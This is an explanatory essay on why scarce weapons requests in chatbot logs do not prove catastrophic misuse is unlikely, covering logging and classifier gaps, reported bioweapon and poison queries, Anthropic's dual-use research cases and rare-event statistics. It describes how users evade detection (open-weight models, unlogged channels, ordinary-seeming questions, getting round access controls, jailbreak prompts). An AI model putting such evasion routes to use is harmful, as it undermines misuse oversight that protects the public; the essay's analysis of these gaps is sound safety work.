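# Why few weapons requests in chatbot logs do not show that catastrophic misuse is unlikely

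## The argument from scarce requests and the steps it skips

Companies that search their own chatbot conversation records find very few requests for help with weapons that could kill many people, and some observers conclude that few people want such help and that the danger is small. The count may well be right, but the conclusion also depends on assumptions about who uses a chatbot, which conversations a company can see and what its software can recognise. The count can be just as low when those assumptions are false.

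### Logs, uplift and catastrophic misuse

A chatbot log is the stored record of conversations between users and a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot normally holds it, and often only for a while. A user who deletes a conversation with the chatbot Claude can expect it to leave the company's back-end storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (Anthropic is the company that makes Claude). If automated checks have flagged the conversation for breaking the rules, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven, under the terms in Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data?*

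Few people read chatbot logs directly. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the tool Anthropic uses to study Claude conversations in bulk. An AI model summarises each conversation, the program groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions of the groups. For general research, the tool protects privacy by discarding any group that comes from too few accounts. For safety work, it keeps the small groups and links results back to accounts, and a small number of authorised employees may open flagged conversations.

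Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) also studied conversations indirectly. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, they had AI models classify a sample of about 1.1 million conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, and no member of the team saw a message, according to the HBS AI Institute. One of their tools, a secure query system, returned results only for groups of 100 or more users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. This sensible rule means that a query about a category with three people in it would return nothing.

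Some logs are public, including *WildChat* (2024), a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT models collected with users' consent, and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a set of about the same size. Anyone can search WildChat with *WildVis* (2024), a tool that shows every conversation from a given hashed IP address, so an outsider can follow a single user from chat to chat.

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to help cause mass casualties, chiefly with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other sources they have, such as search engines, textbooks or a knowledgeable friend. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's investigators judge uplift by speed, scale and depth. A log contains requests and answers, but not what the person could have done without the model. One person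 can ask an alarming question and gain nothing from the answer, while another gains a good deal from a question that reads like coursework.

### Why people look to logs for evidence

Evidence on AI and weapons usually comes from tests. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) is a fairly typical example. Amazon's staff gave the model automated question sets on hazardous biology and chemistry, then combined the scores with independent uplift studies involving people. Expert virologists average 22.1% on one of the question sets, even with internet access. After an early test, OpenAI said that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk of helping someone create a biological threat (Anders, 2024, *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*).

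Such tests give evidence of what a model could help someone do, but Anthropic acknowledges that they cannot show that anyone would use that capability to develop a weapon. While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complained more broadly that the debate about AI harms was happening in a "data vacuum". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, they called on AI companies to publish how often each kind of harmful use occurs, as social media companies do, and argued that a small sample of conversations would be enough for the statistics. A small sample would be enough for common harms, but it would almost certainly miss something that only a few people in a hundred million do.

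Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody had reported a case of biological misuse involving AI, which made it impossible to evaluate the threat directly. Companies and journalists have since reported cases, but logs remain the only large body of evidence on what people do with chatbots.

Studies of ordinary use also tend to be reassuring. David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author of the ChatGPT study, says in Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025) that usage was "more wholesome and practical than I expected". He was talking about general use, and the worry was cheating at school and work, not weapons. The argument from scarce requests extends this kind of reassurance to catastrophic misuse.

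### The argument at full strength

Set out as premises, it runs like this:

1. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.
2. Anyone seeking help with a mass-casualty weapon would ask a chatbot, because it is quick, patient and explains things at the level of the person asking.
3. The company would see the request, because it stores conversations and runs software over them that picks out talk of weapons.
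4. The company sees few such requests.
5. So few people are trying to make such weapons.
6. So the risk of catastrophic misuse is low.

Each of the first four has some support. By July 2025 ChatGPT alone had reached around 10% of the world's adults, according to Chatterji and colleagues. People do tell chatbots startling things. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found WildChat users sharing "alarmingly sensitive" personal information. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* mentions a recent study that found terrorist groups using every major chatbot.

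Companies also catch people who ask. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, summarised by The Decoder, found that since the summer of 2025 hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons and make poisons, and that OpenAI suspended the accounts. Similar requests reached Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. Hundreds of people among hundreds of millions of users is roughly one in a million.

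The conclusion also fits the history of attacks. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites an assessment that lists more than 40 plots and incidents worldwide involving the poison ricin since the late 1970s, or roughly one a year. None caused mass casualties. One reason biological attacks are so rare, according to Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, is that people who want to cause harm choose practical methods, and for almost any purpose a bomb or a gun is cheaper, faster and easier to control than a virus.

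The historical evidence that very few people pursue such weapons is probably the best support for the conclusion that catastrophic misuse is unlikely, and it does not come from chatbot logs. Someone who already accepts that evidence would expect few requests. It is harder to say how far a low count should change the mind of someone who does not, because that depends on how the number of attackers affects the number of requests counted.

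### From an attacker to a counted case

Between a person who wants such a weapon and an entry in a company's statistics there are five steps, and people can drop out at any of them:

k = N × u × c × v × d × r

Here k is the expected number of confirmed cases over some period, and the actual count will vary around it by chance. A logged channel is any way of using a model that lets the provider store and examine the conversation.

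| Symbol | Meaning | Section that examines it |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of people pursuing such a weapon | From the number of requests to the size of the risk |
| u | Share of them who consult a chatbot | Attackers who do not appear in the logs |
| c | Share of those who do so on a logged channel | Attackers who do not appear in the logs |
| v | Share of those whose requests are recognisable | Requests that look ordinary one at a time |
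| d | Share of those whom the detector flags | What a detector can pick out when true cases are very rare |
| r | Share of those whose cases a reviewer examines and confirms | What a detector can pick out when true cases are very rare |
| k | Confirmed cases | What has been found in the logs; How little zero or a few cases can rule out |

Each share is a fraction of the people who remain after the previous step, so multiplying the shares does not assume that the steps are independent. Assuming that attackers "would ask" and that the company "would see" amounts to setting all five shares close to 1.

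There are reasons to doubt that for every one of them. A trained biologist with a laboratory and a library may never put the important questions to a chatbot, which lowers u. Someone who wants a chatbot's help may choose an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, so that anyone can run it on their own hardware without the developer seeing the use. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that nobody can report on such use, but expected most people to prefer hosted versions because running a model takes hardware and expertise. That is plausible, but a person planning a mass killing has a motive for privacy that most people lack. Hosted use can go unrecorded too. Under zero data retention agreements, which some customers have, the provider does not keep the content of conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues excluded trusted organisations with such agreements even from Anthropic's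 safety investigations.

The share v is below 1 because much of the relevant science is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve beneficial or harmful ends. A question about how a virus evades the immune system could come from a vaccine developer. Anthropic's investigators think open malicious intent is often a sign that a person is not very sophisticated, since such people are "committing their dangerous acts in plain sight". If they are right, the requests that companies can count most easily come disproportionately from the people least able to carry out an attack.

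Detection depends on classifiers, programs that label conversations by category, such as weapons-related. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's classifiers with a separate AI rating of the same Claude conversations and found gaps. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group requesting uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These figures date from 2024 and concern fiction, so the share for weapons could be much higher. It can also be zero, if the classifier is not running. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that this happened for 11 months in one stream of the company's traffic. Anthropic's contractors are unlikely to include many would-be attackers, so there may have been no weapons requests to miss, but a search of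 flagged conversations from that stream would have found none whatever the contractors had typed.

After activity is flagged, someone has to decide what the user was doing. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that takes leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, partner organisations and open sources, and reviews the activity by hand. The decision depends partly on definitions. In September 2026 the company published five cases of researchers using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, but said it does not assert that any of them intended harm. Those cases add either five or zero to k, depending on whether the count requires harmful intent.

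Two invented scenarios illustrate the multiplication. In the first, six people are pursuing a weapon and nearly all remain after each step. In the second, 200 people are pursuing one and most drop out early. The table gives the number of people left after each step, with the share in brackets.

| | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a weapon (N) | 6 | 200 |
| Consult a chatbot (u) | 5.4 (0.9) | 100 (0.5) |
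| Use a logged channel (c) | 4.9 (0.9) | 30 (0.3) |
| Make recognisable requests (v) | 4.4 (0.9) | 9 (0.3) |
| Trip the detector (d) | 3.9 (0.9) | 7.2 (0.8) |
| Count as confirmed cases (r, giving k) | 3.5 (0.9) | 3.6 (0.5) |

Both companies would report three or four cases, even though one scenario has more than thirty times as many attackers as the other, so a reader could not tell the scenarios apart from the reported count. Better software would not help much. If the company in the second scenario had a perfect detector and enough reviewers to confirm every true case, its count would rise from 3.6 to 9. The count would still omit 191 people, because 170 never used a logged channel and 21 asked questions that looked ordinary.

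The shares in both scenarios are made up, and someone may think 0.9 is closer to the truth, but they have to argue for it with evidence from outside the log. Solving the formula for N gives N = k / (u × c × v × d × r), so calculating N from k requires the product of the shares, which is about 0.59 in the first scenario and 0.018 in the second. A company can estimate d by running its own test requests past the detector, and r from its own case files. It can estimate v much less reliably. Its log contains no information about u and c, because a person who never opened the chatbot, or who ran a different one at home, left nothing in it. *When an empty log is evidence* covers how accurately someone must know these shares before an absence of requests is informative.

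Even an exact value of N would not settle the last premise, that the risk is low. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI publication *Transformer*, treats the danger as depending on whom the tools help most. Its example is the average American mass shooter, a man in his mid-thirties without particular expertise or resources. It is uncertain whether he would choose a bioweapon over bullets if he had the chance, or would need a doctorate and a laboratory first. Six people with a laboratory could be more dangerous than 200 without one.

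## What has been found in the logs

Most of the public record on weapons requests in chatbot logs comes from three large studies of conversations and two sets of company findings. The studies cover more than three million conversations in total, and none of the teams looked for weapons requests. The companies reported findings about weapons but not how many conversations or users they searched.

| Source | Unit counted | What the search covered | Who searched, and how | Result for weapons |
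|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WildChat* | Turn (a user's message and the reply, each checked separately) | 2,639,415 turns in 1,039,785 conversations, April 2023 to May 2024 | University and non-profit researchers, with two toxicity classifiers | No weapons category |
| *LMSYS-Chat-1M* | Conversation | 1,000,000 conversations, April to August 2023 | University researchers, with OpenAI's moderation tool | No weapons category |
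| Chatterji and colleagues | Message | One message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, May 2024 to mid-2025 | OpenAI staff and academics, with an AI model sorting messages into 24 categories | No weapons category |
| *Wall Street Journal* findings, as told by The Decoder | User | Unpublished | Unpublished | Hundreds |
| Anthropic, case studies | Case | Unpublished | Anthropic's investigators | Five, with no claim of harmful intent |
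| Anthropic, 30-day sweep | Research effort | Activity tied to adversarial state institutions, amount unpublished | Anthropic | About 35, most of them ordinary civilian science |

WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and the ChatGPT study had no category for weapons requests and did not count them, so their results are not evidence that such requests are rare.

### Two public datasets

The WildChat team offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two public web pages, with no account needed. In return, visitors agreed in two separate steps to let the team publish their conversations. The LMSYS conversations came from a website where visitors could talk to one of 25 models or compare two, and where a public ranking of the models kept people coming back. About half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B because it was the site's default model.

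Both teams searched for harmful content with general-purpose tools. The WildChat team ran OpenAI's moderation tool and a classifier called Detoxify on the conversations, and at least one of them flagged 10.46% of user messages. The OpenAI tool mostly flagged sexual content. Its other categories were harassment, hate, self-harm and violence. The LMSYS team used only the OpenAI tool and counted a conversation as unsafe if the tool flagged any message in it. It found 54,427 unsafe conversations, including 33,968 with sexual content and 9,499 with violent content. The OpenAI tool might have flagged a weapons request that mentioned killing people as violence. Neither tool would probably have flagged a calmly worded technical question about a pathogen.

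The tools also missed a good deal of harmful content in the categories they did cover. Only 3.73% of WildChat's user messages were flagged by both programs, and when the team hand-checked some that only one program had flagged, most were toxic. The LMSYS team built a deliberately hard test from 110 messages, most of them toxic, that an earlier version of OpenAI's tool had failed to flag. On this test, where 1 is a perfect score, a newer version scored 0.36 and GPT-4 scored 0.71. Ordinary traffic would be easier, so 0.36 is not the tool's general accuracy, but the team expected the dataset to contain more harmful content than the tool had found.

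The LMSYS team also sorted prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 groups by similarity and had GPT-4 summarise the prompts closest to the centre of each group. Three of the groups covered unsafe topics. The average group held a twentieth of the prompts, so a topic with a few dozen prompts would be absorbed into a larger group and not show up separately.

Anyone could still search both datasets for weapons requests, since both teams chose to leave harmful conversations in, but the results would be hard to interpret. WildChat's users probably came largely from the IT world and from the Reddit forums where people had posted the link, and the team suspected that anonymity drew people who wanted to say things they would avoid on a site that required registration. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation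 sessions in which users probe and compare models and tend to put adversarial and explicit prompts first. An alarming question on such a site may well be a test of whether the model refuses.

Those features would raise the number of alarming requests above the level in ordinary use, but others would lower the number of serious ones. A person planning an attack has an obvious reason to avoid a web page that asks twice for permission to publish the conversation. The models were also weaker. Both collections end by May 2024, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. People had less reason to ask a chatbot for that kind of help when it could not give much.

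Newer public data exist, but they are harder to use. A larger WildChat release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in the release's later traffic that did not look like conversation. To avoid most of them, the study uses only conversations from before September 2024. Researchers with other purposes may also discard the conversations that matter here. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat and removed those in which the chatbot refused at once and those with a label such as adversarial or explicit, before drawing a sample of 100,000. This makes sense for a study of how ordinary conversations go wrong, but a weapons request that the chatbot immediately refused would probably not have reached the sample.

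### OpenAI's study of ordinary use

The ChatGPT study is much closer to ordinary use, because its sample came from the most popular chatbot rather than a research site. Chatterji and colleagues had the model GPT-5-mini assign each randomly chosen message to a category, with up to ten earlier messages as context. The 24 categories include translation, tutoring, recipes, computer programming, and games and role play, but none is for weapons, crime or other harm. A request for help making a poison would most likely fall under how-to advice, along with questions about household repairs.

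The sample also excludes business customers, people who used ChatGPT without logging in, users who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. These are reasonable choices for economists who want to describe typical use, but OpenAI bans accounts that it catches asking for help with weapons, so the study could not include anyone OpenAI had already caught and banned.

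Even without the exclusions, the sample would be too small to detect rare weapons requests. ChatGPT's consumer plans carried 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a day a year later. If the average over the period was about 1.5 billion, the sample holds roughly one message in every 550,000. Suppose 500 users had each sent 100 messages about weapons, or 50,000 in all. The expected number in the sample would be about 0.1, so it would most likely contain none. The smallest categories the team reports, games and role play and data analysis, each make up 0.4% of messages, or about ten million a day at the June 2025 volume.

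### Hundreds of ChatGPT users

The *Wall Street Journal* published its investigation on 25 July 2026, and most of the information circulating about it comes from other outlets' summaries. The summaries all report that people asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and that OpenAI closed their accounts. Those that give a number put it in the hundreds, but they differ on the period it covers.

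Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, dates the requests to "last summer", meaning the summer of 2025. The Decoder dates them to the period *since* last summer, as does a Korean newspaper article, 이 (2026), in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”*, which says they began with an upgrade of ChatGPT that summer. The detailed Romanian paraphrase in Mediafax's *WSJ* dates several of the exchanges to early 2026, which fits only if the period continued after the summer. The "hundreds" of requests therefore most likely came over a period of up to a year, from mid-2025 to some point before the article appeared. If they had all come in a single summer, the monthly rate would be about four times as high.

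OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons, according to Pearl. A poisoner usually has one or a few victims in mind. Mediafax describes a user who asked how to make ricin and then said something about killing their parents, which is a threat of murder, not of mass casualties. Ricin is a poison that international treaties ban as a weapon, and the summaries do not explain whether OpenAI counted it as a poison or as a biological weapon. The number of users who asked about anything that could kill on a large scale may be well below the headline figure.

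It is also unclear what these people wanted. Pearl reads the Journal's account as strongly implying real use of ChatGPT rather than planned safety exercises. Mediafax reports that other companies' chatbots received similar requests, and that people familiar with the exchanges could not tell whether the users were trying to make weapons or testing the chatbots. Both accounts can be true, since a member of the public testing ChatGPT out of curiosity is also a real user. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed some of the ChatGPT exchanges and judged some of the answers dangerously accurate, but they did not assess the people who asked.

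A police investigation might have settled the question for some of the accounts, but OpenAI did not notify the police. It says it reports conversations when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm, according to IBTimes UK, and US law does not generally require more. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* likewise describes suspensions without any report to law enforcement. When an account is suspended without a report, nobody outside the company can find out whether the person had a laboratory, lost interest, or carried on with a different chatbot.

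For its figure of "hundreds" of users, the Journal relied on current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and weapons researchers, not on official statistics. Pearl notes that the article does not fully explain how anyone detected the requests. The figure includes only the users somebody noticed, who could be nearly all such users or a small part of them.

Mediafax also reports employees' claim that requests for help with mass killing are increasing, but gives no figures. The claim may be true, but the number of messages sent to ChatGPT grew more than fivefold between July 2024 and July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, so the number of alarming messages would have grown just as much even if their share had stayed the same. Staff were also looking harder. The Decoder reports that employees kept finding problematic responses after GPT-5's release, and such findings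 tend to make people keep looking.

### Anthropic's five cases and its 30-day sweep

Anthropic gives far more detail in its threat report of September 2026, and the people in it are nothing like the ricin user. All of them are working scientists, and all five cases involve help with research:

- A platform that served dozens of life-science researchers sent Claude a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request.
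- One researcher spent several weeks, and thousands of messages, planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals.
- A customer of a reseller had Claude draft a complete grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. It took about an hour.
- A researcher built an atlas of venom molecules and a program for optimising them, with painkillers and other medicines as the stated aim.
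- Another researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports.

The amount of help varied a lot. The bird flu researcher could use only Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked the work. The company judged the help "primarily clerical". Claude wrote the orthopoxvirus application from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan. The classifier did not block it because the project aimed to weaken the virus, but knowing which genes disable the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that effect.

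In the chikungunya case, the blocked request led to the investigation. The classifier allowed most of the venom and toxin work. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from a region where the company does not offer it. A count of accounts banned for weapons requests would therefore not have included either case, although the company considered both serious enough to publish.

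Anthropic presents the cases as evidence of substantial dual-use research tied to states of concern, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It says the people doing this research routinely get round its access controls and often know that the work could serve harmful ends, though some of the scientists may not know the purpose of the programmes they work for. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions, the countries and most of the biological agents. The company also concludes that advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only to vetted users, with enough data retained to spot misuse. The cases illustrate why a classifier cannot catch misuse on its own, but Anthropic chose which cases to publish.

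Separately, Anthropic searched 30 days of use that it had linked to the institutions of adversarial states and counted about 35 research projects. Some had notable dual-use potential, but most were ordinary civilian science. Some press accounts wrongly called all 35 concerning, perhaps because the sentence before the figure in Anthropic's report describes the five cases as examples of "potentially concerning activity". If most of the projects were ordinary, at most about 17 were not, but Anthropic does not give the number.

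Nobody can calculate a rate for Claude's users in general from the 35, because Anthropic chose the activity for its institutional ties and does not state how much of it there was. The sweep would not have covered a lone individual with no such ties who asked about a weapon during the same 30 days, or a scientist at a state institution whose connection Anthropic had not noticed.

### Whether the biological cases are new

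To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that its platform might be contributing to biological weapons development, which implies that Anthropic's own earlier threat reports contained no such case. Someone reading the reports in order would see no cases and then five, and might conclude that misuse had risen sharply in 2026.

A change in what the company looks for explains at least part of the difference. Anthropic judged its 2025 models too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, so it aimed their safeguards mostly at novices who wanted to recreate known weapons, not at virologists planning experiments. The company has since released stronger models, notably Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use questions, and more expert work now triggers those safeguards. No earlier sweep of state-linked activity has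 been published, so there is no earlier number to compare with 35.

Some of this use could have happened earlier without anyone reporting it. The bird flu researcher worked with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, and switched to another weak model only when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. Some real growth is also plausible, because a model that can draft a grant application in an hour gives scientists more reason to use it, and resellers have a business interest in finding more customers. The published material is not enough to separate real growth from the effect of searching in a new place, and Anthropic does not claim that it is.

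### Messages, accounts and people

The formula in the previous section counts people, because people carry out attacks. Most published figures use a different unit, which can change the result by a large factor.

WildChat reports how often users pasted in well-known prompts for getting round a chatbot's refusals. One, written to extract sexual stories, appeared 3,903 times from 211 users, an average of more than 18 times per user. Another, meant for general use, appeared 2,337 times from 531 users. The sexual prompt therefore appeared in more messages, although more people used the general one.

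WildChat's user counts are approximate because they are counts of IP addresses, and some people's addresses changed mid-conversation. The original release has about five conversations per address. After some filtering of the larger release, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* has 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses, or about 1.4 each. People are unlikely to have started so many fewer conversations, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* treats its user-level results from WildChat with caution.

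The rate of harmful content in a dataset also depends on whether it is counted per conversation or per message. OpenAI's tool flagged 5.4% of the LMSYS conversations. WildChat reports that the tool flagged 3.08% of user messages in a sample of 1,000 examples from the same dataset. The rate per conversation tends to be higher because one flagged message is enough to mark a whole conversation.

Figures also change units when they are repeated. OpenAI's announcement of the ChatGPT study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, refers to an analysis of 1.5 million conversations, but the paper has about 1.1 million conversations and, separately, 1.58 million messages from around 130,000 users. In the Korean article by 이, the Journal's hundreds of *users* became hundreds of *queries*. If each user asked ten questions, the number of queries would be ten times the number of users. OpenAI's statement that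 most of the requests concerned poisons was also about queries, so a few persistent people could have sent many of the poison requests.

A headline rate can depend heavily on whether it counts users or messages. Suppose the hundreds reported by the Journal were 500 users who each sent 20 messages about weapons in a year (both numbers are invented for illustration). About 700 million people used ChatGPT each week in July 2025, so the rate would be one user in 1.4 million. At 2.6 billion messages a day, it would be about one message in 95 million over a year. A company could truthfully publish either rate, and the second would sound more reassuring because it is nearly 70 times lower.

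Counting accounts can overstate or understate the number of people. Chatterji and colleagues expect the number of ChatGPT accounts to exceed the number of people somewhat, since one person may have several. In the orthopoxvirus case, a single Claude account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, including the one who wrote the grant application, and they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with the model within days. Anthropic counts this as one case, and does the same for the chikungunya platform with its dozens of researchers. The number of people behind the five cases could therefore be five or many times that.

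## How little zero or a few cases can rule out

Suppose a company solved every counting problem described so far. It picked a million users at random, read everything they had typed, recognised every request for help with a mass-casualty weapon, and found none. On a service with as many users as ChatGPT, a couple of thousand people could still be making such requests. Doctors have used the calculation behind this figure since the 1980s to estimate how risky a treatment could be when it has not yet harmed anyone.

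### The rule of three

Let p be the share of users who have made such a request. A randomly chosen user has made none with probability 1 − p, so n users chosen independently have all made none with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, this probability is tiny, and an empty sample would be a remarkable coincidence. By convention, statisticians rule out a value of p if it would give an empty sample less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the solution of

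(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if none of n independent trials produces a case, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explained the rule to doctors using the example of a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in its first 167. The upper limit on the new agent's rate was therefore 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's rate. The old agent would also have caused no serious reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time, so the new agent's record was hardly evidence that it was safer.

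Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the risk per operation still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, for surgeons to recommend a technique based on one such series.

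Chatbot samples are much larger than surgical ones, but they also come from a much larger population. The table gives the highest rate that can't be ruled out when a random sample contains no cases, and how many of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users (as of July 2025) that rate would represent.

| Users sampled, with no cases found | Highest compatible rate | Users at that rate, out of 700 million |
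|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 23 in a million | 16,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 2,100 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 210 |
| 210 million | 1 in 70 million | 10 |

The first row uses roughly the number of users whose messages made up one of the samples in OpenAI's study of ordinary use. If that study had looked for weapons requests and found none, up to 16,000 users could still have been making them.

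The last row slightly overstates the sample needed, because the rule of three assumes that the sample is a negligible part of the population. If ten people on a service are making weapons requests, a random sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them once it covers about 26% of all users. For 700 million users, that is about 181 million. The 26% applies however large the service is, so a sample covering a small fraction of users can't rule out ten people making such requests. These figures also assume no missed cases and no false alarms.

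The *Wall Street Journal* put the number of these ChatGPT users in the hundreds. If it was 500, a random sample of a million users would contain 0.7 of them on average, and none about half the time. An analyst who drew an empty sample might well report that nobody was making weapons requests, at a time when OpenAI was suspending hundreds of accounts for them.

### Counts of one, two or five

Similar reasoning works for small counts above zero. When cases are rare and independent, the number in a sample follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected count. The upper limit of an exact 95% interval is the expected count that would produce a count as low as the observed one, or lower, only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the expected count that would produce one as high, or higher, only 2.5% of the time. The limits in the table come from McMaster University's *Confidence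 Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution*, and the last column applies them to 700 million users.

| Cases found among 1 million sampled users | 95% limits on the expected count | Implied number among 700 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 0 to 2,600 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 18 to 3,900 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 | 170 to 5,100 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 430 to 6,100 |
| 5 | 1.62 to 11.67 | 1,100 to 8,200 |

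The upper limit for zero cases is 3.69 here, although the rule of three gives 3. The usual 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. A rate cannot be below zero, so after a zero count the only possible error is on the upper side, and the interval gives 97.5% confidence, as the statistics software company GraphPad explains in *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*. The rule of three puts the whole 5% on the upper side. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, trace it to this one-sided version of the exact method and show that none of the other popular frequentist methods (those judged by how often they would be wrong in repeated use) leads to it.

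Small counts are also poor evidence of a trend. Suppose a company confirms two cases one year and five the next. If the underlying rate had not changed, each of the seven cases would have been equally likely to fall in either year, and five or more would have fallen in the second year about 23% of the time. The increase could therefore easily be due to chance.

A change from no cases to five is harder to attribute to chance. If the rate were constant, all five would fall in the second of two equal periods only one time in 32. Anthropic's reports went from no biological cases to five, but the company had also changed what it looked for, so the increase probably reflects the new search more than any change in what users did.

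### What a prior adds

The true rate may be well below the upper limit of 3/n. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, treat that limit as a worst case and propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate after a zero count, a value chosen to keep the largest expected error as small as possible. For a million users with no cases, the best estimate is 0.4 in a million, or 280 people among 700 million.

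Calculating how probable each possible rate is requires a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior, a set of weights on the possible rates chosen before looking at the data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses beta priors, which have two parameters, *a* and *b*. Such a prior works as though the analyst had already seen *a* cases among *a* + *b* users. After *r* cases among *n* real users, the parameters become *a* + *r* and *b* + *n* − *r*.

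Analysts who want to express ignorance usually choose between two of these priors. The uniform prior gives every rate from 0 to 1 the same weight. It has a = b = 1, as though the analyst had seen one case among two users, and after a zero count its upper 95% limit is about 3/(n + 1), practically the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior has a = b = 0.5, as though the analyst had seen half a case in one user, and its limit is about 1.9/n. The limits differ mainly because the uniform prior adds half a case more than the Jeffreys prior. That difference would not matter in a sample with hundreds of real cases, but after a zero count the imaginary cases are the only ones. For any sample size, the upper limit approaches zero as a does.

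| Method, after no cases among 1 million users | Rate per million | People among 700 million |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided exact interval, upper limit | 3.7 | 2,600 |
| Rule of three, or Bayesian limit with uniform prior | 3.0 | 2,100 |
| Bayesian limit with Jeffreys prior | 1.9 | 1,300 |
| Best estimate of Quigley and colleagues | 0.4 | 280 |

These methods give figures that differ by a factor of about nine on the same data, though even the lowest is far from zero. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable treatment of zero counts in classical statistics and concluded that they need a Bayesian treatment. That seems right to the extent that the prior matters, but the analyst must then choose one.

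Winkler and colleagues think both standard priors are unrealistic because they put half their weight on rates above 50%. Nobody thinks half of all patients might react badly to a contrast agent, or half of all chatbot users might want a weapon. For the contrast agent, they instead used a prior centred on the old agent's risk of 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper limit on the new agent's risk was 0.11%, compared with 1.8% under the rule of three.

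An analyst of weapons requests could likewise start from the rarity of past attacks and plots. This is legitimate and would produce a much lower limit, but that limit would rest largely on the history of attacks, and finding no cases in the sample would add little. The section *From the number of requests to the size of the risk* covers how good that history is as evidence.

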